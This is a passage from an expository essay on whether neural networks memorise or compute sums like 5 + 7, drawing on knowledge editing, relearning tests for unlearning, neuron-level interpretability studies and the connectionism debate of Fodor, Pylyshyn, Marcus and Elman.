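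Edits therefore seem to spread more through shared weights than through logical connections. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar. In a model that knew both Chinese and English, edits in one language hardly affected answers in the other, and the gradients for the two languages had almost nothing in common. Qin and colleagues point out that they found only a correlation and did not show that similar gradients cause edits to spread.

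Somebody's citizenship could have been different, but no consistent arithmetic has 5 + 7 = 13 and every other sum unchanged, so an edited sum has no correct set of consequences to test. Seeing which other answers change is still useful. If the model stores whole sums, an edit to 5 + 7 could leave every other answer unchanged, perhaps even the answer to 7 + 5. If the edit changes a lookup for numbers ending in 5 and 7, then 15 + 7 and 25 + 47 should go wrong too. If it shifts the model's internal representation of 7, many sums containing a 7 should become less accurate.

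However, editing methods are designed to leave other facts unchanged, so a change confined to one sum might reflect the method more than how the model adds. The edited model could also still answer 12 to "five plus seven", or 5 to 12 − 7. The edit would then have changed the answer to one question without removing the old fact. A model that had never seen the sum in any form would not have that fact stored.

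### Testing whether a fact has really gone

Unlearning researchers use the relearning effect to test whether facts have been deleted. They take a set of facts that an unlearning method should have removed, retrain the model on some of them and ask it about the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others. If the model can again answer questions about the facts it wasn't retrained on, the information was still in the weights and the method had only stopped the model from giving it.

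Most methods do badly on this test. For three sets of facts learned in pretraining, no method came close to halving the model's accuracy on the remaining facts after it was retrained on some of them. But when the model had learned a set of random birthdays in later fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining it on some birthdays did not bring back the others. Facts added to a finished model may therefore be easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining, which would include a sum as common as 5 + 7.

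One objection is that even after complete deletion, a little retraining might let the model work out the missing facts from what remains, without having kept them. This is a minor worry for independent facts, but it is the main difficulty for addition because sums are related to one another.

Suppose a method removed every single-digit sum from a model and left no trace. If a researcher then retrained the model on 80 of the 100 sums, the model could work out many of the other 20 from those 80, as Ootani's small networks often did for last digits. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the method had failed. If the 20 sums did not come back, the result would be easier to interpret, because neither leftover memory nor the pattern in the other sums had been enough to restore them.

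### Overwriting the whole addition table

A toolkit released in 2026 applies a very similar procedure to addition. Its manual, *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, covers the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and pretrained models with between about 100 million and 1.5 billion weights. The procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers to all 81 sums, so that it definitely knows them.
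2. Fine-tune a copy on one fixed wrong answer for each sum, chosen at random from the numbers 2 to 36. The model might learn that 5 + 7 is 31, for example.
3. Fine-tune a copy of that model on the correct answers to 57 of the sums, and test it on the other 24.

In each stage, the model trains on each of its sums 200 times. The toolkit then measures the probability the model gives every answer from 2 to 36, for all 81 sums. This can reveal more than the model's top choice. For instance, after the second stage a model might answer 31 to 5 + 7 but still give 12 the second-highest probability.

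The manual describes the method and reports no results. It proposes that if the 24 sums recover, the model has relearned arithmetic, and that if only the 57 recover, it has relearned only those answers. But the 24 could also recover because the second stage never removed them. The toolkit doesn't include a model that started with no knowledge of addition, so it can't be used to distinguish relearning from knowledge that was never removed. Training a network with random starting weights on the same 57 sums would give a rough comparison, because that network would also lack everything else a model learns about numbers in pretraining.

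Reversed pairs are another problem. The toolkit picks the 24 sums at random without keeping each sum and its reverse together, so on average about 15 of them will have their reverse among the 57. With only 24 sums, the results would also be imprecise. Even if the model got all of them right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 86% to 100%.

Other parts of the toolkit come closer to separating memory from relearning. In one, the model with correct answers and the model with wrong answers both train on the same 57 sums. They learn to answer with the correct sum plus 18, so that 5 + 7 becomes 30. If overwriting destroyed the correct sums, the model with wrong answers should be worse at extending this rule to the other 24. In another, the model has to add 18 to the correct sum when the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 when it is smaller. The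 answer to 5 + 7 is then 21 and the answer to 7 + 5 is 30, so a model can no longer get one answer by swapping the numbers in the other sum.

The made-up answers from the second stage would allow a cleaner test, which the toolkit does not include. A researcher could restore the correct answers to all 81 sums, retrain the model on 57 of the made-up answers and see whether the other 24 return. The model could not work out from other sums that 5 + 7 is supposed to be 31, so if it gave that answer more often than an otherwise identical model that had never learned it, some of the overwritten memory must have survived.

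## What survival shows about memorised and distributed computation

Suppose a network trains on data without 5 + 7, 7 + 5 or any other statement of that sum, and still answers 12. The right answer is only weak evidence that the network computes addition, and it is no evidence that the computation is distributed, which is a separate claim about where in the network it happens.

### What a right answer rules out

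If networks trained without the sum keep getting it right over many runs, the answer did not depend on that item in the training data. This is strong evidence against a store of separate answers. But at least four other processes would also produce 12:

1. A general algorithm, such as adding angles or adding column by column, works for any pair of numbers.
2. Interpolation places the answer between its neighbours, 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 8 = 13, much as one model seems to have done with digits missing from its training.
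3. A reused lookup for numbers ending in 5 and 7, learned from sums such as 25 + 47, supplies the last digit, and a rough estimate supplies the size.
4. A restatement that the researcher failed to remove, such as 12 − 7 = 5, gives the answer away.

Suppose someone initially considers stored sums, an algorithm, interpolation and reused lookups equally likely. Suppose also that a network with stored sums has a 5% chance of guessing the right answer, 12, while a network using any of the other processes has a 95% chance of producing it. After one right answer, the probability of stored sums falls from 25% to under 2%. The other three rise to about 33% each, so they are as hard to tell apart as before.

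Interpolation is especially hard to exclude in ordinary addition, because the sums rise in equal steps and the midpoint between two neighbours is always right. It is easier to detect when the network has to give only the last digit. The neighbours of 5 + 5 are 5 + 4 and 5 + 6, whose last digits are 9 and 1. Their midpoint is 5, but the right answer is 0. Liu and Lu (2026) chose modular arithmetic for their experiments in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* partly because high accuracy on unseen items can come from shortcuts as well as from a rule.

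In people too, a right answer doesn't show how it was reached. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, describes a doctor known as DRC, whom Elizabeth Warrington studied after a blood vessel burst in his brain. DRC said he often knew roughly what a sum came to but no longer knew the exact answer. He could still work out 8 + 4 by counting up from 8, and he did well on untimed arithmetic tests. When he had to answer quickly, he was much slower than healthy people and somewhat less accurate, even on sums as easy as 5 + 7. The review *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes another patient who was very bad at recalling sums but excellent at deriving them from other sums.

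DRC's slowness showed that he was working out sums rather than recalling them. A transformer that answers in a single token does about the same amount of computation for every sum, so researchers can't tell from its response time which it is doing and have to study its mistakes or its internal computation instead.

### Where the work happens

A removal test cannot show which parts of the network produce an answer, and memorised answers can be spread as widely across the network as computed ones.

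The training data for the small transformer in *Reason to Rote* contained 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with every digit of the answer wrong. The model learned these false answers almost perfectly, including 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the true sum is 7564. If it had looked up each false answer using the whole question as a key, blocking any part of the question should have destroyed the memory. The researchers tested this by disabling the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that carried particular digits forward. The false answers became less likely, but no single pair of digits was essential to them. Disabling the heads that carried the two leading digits damaged genuine addition more than it damaged the memorised answers.

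The network had also stored its false answers in neurons it used for adding. The neuron that mattered most for 6108 responded to broad ranges of sums both before and after the network learned the false answer, but its activity on that one sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers put back the activity from before the memorisation, the network mostly lost the false answers and got all the held-out sums right. They studied only the first digit of each answer, so the network could compute the later digits differently.

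A computation that covers many sums can depend on relatively few neurons, such as the 28 addition neurons in Llama. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks trained on modular addition with 35% of their training answers wrong. The researchers could remove a large share of the neurons without harming accuracy on held-out sums. Wider networks needed more neurons to keep that accuracy, but the number grew more slowly than the width.

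Whether a computation is local can also depend on the unit researchers count. Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition examples, many with wrong answers, then tried to divide the neurons into a group that held the rule and a group that held the wrong answers. The rule group did better on held-out sums than the full network, but separating the weights by frequency worked much better. The rule was spread over many neurons, but within each neuron it was concentrated in one frequency, so it could be called local if researchers counted frequencies instead of neurons.

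### A model trained both to memorise and to add

In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that memorising and generalising use separable neurons. They trained two models to add four numbers between 1 and 999. Whenever the third and fourth numbers were one of ten fixed pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training answer was a made-up code instead of the total. These exceptions made up 1% of the training data. One model was a GPT-2 trained from scratch, and the other was a pretrained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

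The researchers stopped training while the models were still inconsistent. On new sums containing one of the ten pairs, a model gave the code 62% of the time and the true total 38% of the time. Swapping the first two numbers sometimes changed which one it gave, although the swap affected neither the total nor the memorised pair. The researchers compared a model's activity before and after such swaps to look for differences associated with which answer it gave rather than with the question. They found few in the early layers and more in the later ones.

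They then shifted the activity of the neurons that best predicted the behaviour, to push each model from one answer to the other.

| Model | Intended change | Changed as intended | No change | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | From code to total | 70.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 | From total to code | 67.6% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | From code to total | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | From total to code | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

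After the researchers repeated Llama's fine-tuning with a different random seed, the same neurons also worked, changing 77.1% of codes to totals and 57.4% of totals to codes.

This is good evidence that researchers can tell from a model's activity which kind of answer it will give, and that they can influence which kind it gives. It is weaker evidence about where the model stores the ten pairs or does its addition. The "neurons" here are entries in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and every layer adds to that list. Shifting an entry could switch the model between two processes that are both spread over the whole network.

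A further test supports the idea of a switch. Huang and colleagues applied the neurons they had found with addition to a reading task, in which Llama had to name the colour linked to a person. The model could either infer the colour from the text or repeat one it had often seen with that name. The addition neurons moved it from the remembered colour to the inferred one in 65.9% of cases, exactly as often as neurons found with the reading task, so the addition neurons are very unlikely to have been storing the ten number pairs. The transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction, from inferring to remembering (22.8%), and neurons from the reading task had little effect on addition.

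The control is less convincing than it looks. When the researchers shifted randomly chosen neurons, the model never gave the intended answer, but it never gave its original answer either. The random shifts ranged up to the largest shift in the real test, so they were probably bigger on average and broke the model. At least one test may also have used as few as 13 cases, since Llama's results in the table for changing codes to totals match 12 out of 13 and 1 out of 13.

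Another limit of the design is that it can't show whether a model recalls or computes 5 + 7. The researchers could tell which process produced the answer because the code and the total are different. A model that has memorised 5 + 7 = 12 and can also compute it will answer 12 either way.

### What a wrong answer rules out

A network that stores each answer separately should get 5 + 7 wrong if that sum was left out of its training data. But a network that has learned the rule can also get it wrong, as Liu and Lu found with noisy training data.

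The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 places. In the most extreme case, 80% of the training answers were wrong, which left about 1,280 correct sums, or 10% of all possible sums. The network memorised wrong answers and did badly on held-out sums, so its answers alone suggested that it had not learned to add.

Liu and Lu then looked at its weights. Each neuron in this simple network has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Each list can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. For each neuron, they found the strongest wave in the answer list, kept the waves of that frequency in all three lists and deleted everything else. The filtered network got almost all the held-out sums right. A network built from the deleted parts mostly reproduced the wrong answers in the training data.

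The filter might seem to supply the rule itself, since Liu and Lu based it on a known solution to modular addition. But it only chooses which frequency to keep. To add correctly, a neuron's waves also need the right phases, meaning the positions at which they start:

*phase for the first number + phase for the second number = phase for the answer*

The filter does not change the phases learned in training, and those phases closely matched this equation. The network must therefore have learned the rule during training, even though the wrong answers it had memorised masked it.

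Barron and White's networks probably did not fail for this reason, because their training data contained no wrong answers that could hide a rule. But Barron and White judged the networks only by their answers, and Hartmann and colleagues note that tests based on output underestimate what a model's weights contain. Researchers could use a filter like Liu and Lu's to look for a hidden rule, but they would need to adapt it to addition that does not wrap around.

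Whether a network fails can also depend on when it is tested. A network that will eventually grok seems only to have memorised its training data if training stops too soon. Testing late can be just as misleading. By step 4,000, the transformer in *Reason to Rote* gave the true answer to nearly all the sums whose training answers were false, although it had never seen the true ones. It started to lose them after step 5,000, as it memorised the false ones. In Liu and Lu's networks, by contrast, accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the right ones.

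The random seed can also determine whether a network succeeds or fails, as Ootani's repeated runs showed. And a network may be unable to produce an answer that never appeared as an answer in its training data. If 17 is such an answer and is a single token, each update can only make it less likely, however well the network has learned where 8 and 9 belong. This problem was central to an argument about neural networks that is much older than large language models.

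### The dispute over extending a rule

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against the theory that the mind is, at the level of thought, a network of simple connected units. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book could know one of these sentences and not the other, because each entry can be learned without the rest, but native speakers do not have such gaps.

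Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts are made of the same parts, which the mind can put together in either order. They accepted that a network could be the hardware for such a system. But they objected that nothing about networks in general requires them to be systematic, so a theory based only on networks leaves systematicity unexplained.

They wanted to know why someone who can do one sum can always do closely related ones. They never denied that a network could get particular cases right, so a network that answers a held-out 5 + 7 would not have changed their minds. They were describing the kind of gap found in Lee and colleagues' network, which got a sum right in only one of its two orders about a tenth of the time.

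In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly assumed that connectionists do without structured representations. Many connectionists had tried to build such representations into networks, so the need for structure could not be the main disagreement between the two sides.

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) made the narrower, testable claim that the standard networks of the time could sometimes generalise inside their training space but could not extend a rule such as "copy the input" outside it. He counted an item as inside a network's training space if each of its features appeared somewhere in training, even if never in that combination.

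In one experiment, Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. They learned the task when he trained them on all 1,024. He then trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested them on odd ones. Given a row of 1s, a network copied every digit except the last, which it turned into a 0. Adults whom Marcus informally asked about a shorter version copied the final 1 as well. He accepted that the network's answer fit its training data, in which the last digit had always been 0, but it did not follow the rule that people infer.

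The networks fail because each output unit has its own incoming weights, which training adjusts according to that unit's own error. The unit for the last digit had only been trained to output 0, and training the other nine units to copy their digits could not change its weights. More examples of the same kind would not help. Marcus also trained a network to copy all the numbers and then to reverse even ones, but it still failed to reverse odd ones.

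By Marcus's definition, a held-out 5 + 7 is inside the training space as long as 5 comes first in some other sum and 7 comes second in another, so a model that gets it right doesn't contradict his claim. He discusses an early test of the same kind, in which Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees. The network got three of the four held-out facts right in one run and all four in another, but every person in those facts had a unit that had already been used in training. Marcus objected that the network could not apply "sister" or "mother" to new people.

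The boundary of the training space depends on how the input is encoded. Marcus's networks had a separate unit for each digit position. NanoGPT uses the same embedding for a 5 in every column, so a 5 in a new column is not an entirely new feature. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues' networks got most such sums right. The models that had never calculated with zero faced a test closer to Marcus's, and they failed it.

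Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, answered that a network's failure on entirely new features is not a serious flaw, since a cat that grows up without seeing horizontal stripes also fails to develop neurons that respond to them. He was more interested in whether a network can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar position.

Elman trained a network to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language. The word "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network hardly ever predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 trials, it treated "boy" as a suitable next word. It had seen "boy" with many of the same verbs as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so it represented these words in similar ways and applied what it had learned about the others to "boy". Similarly,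 under the parallelogram theory, a model can learn where 7 belongs from other sums.

With much more training, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman thought this reasonable, because a common word that never appears in some position may be absent for a reason. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice". Marcus had seen a similar decline in his own simulations but concluded that the network had made the right prediction for the wrong reason. Elman's position suits language, which has many real exceptions, better than it suits addition, where every pair of numbers has a sum.

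The decline also requires a particular kind of training data. Elman's training data repeatedly followed "the girl talks to" with other words, and each example made the network a little less likely to predict "boy". If 5 + 7 is missing altogether, no example pairs it with a different answer, so nothing directly trains the network away from 12. One of Barron and White's networks briefly got held-out additions right and then lost them, so training on other problems must have caused the loss.

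### Tests that would separate the views

The table shows what each view predicts for a well-trained network that has learned most of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and whose training data contains no restatements of the removed sums.

| Test | The remaining sums determine the missing one | Separate stored answers | Partial rules and reused lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 | Right | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Right |
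| Remove all 200 sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | Right | Wrong, and equally wrong if the 200 sums are random | About the right size but the wrong last digit, unless smaller lookups fill the gap; right if the 200 sums are random |
| Test on numbers above 99 | Right only if the method also works for new numbers | Wrong | Last digit often right, size often wrong |
| Switch off neurons that many sums share | Errors throughout the table | Errors in many sums if stored answers share neurons; if each answer has its own neurons, there are no shared ones to switch off | Errors mainly in sums that fit the missing patterns |
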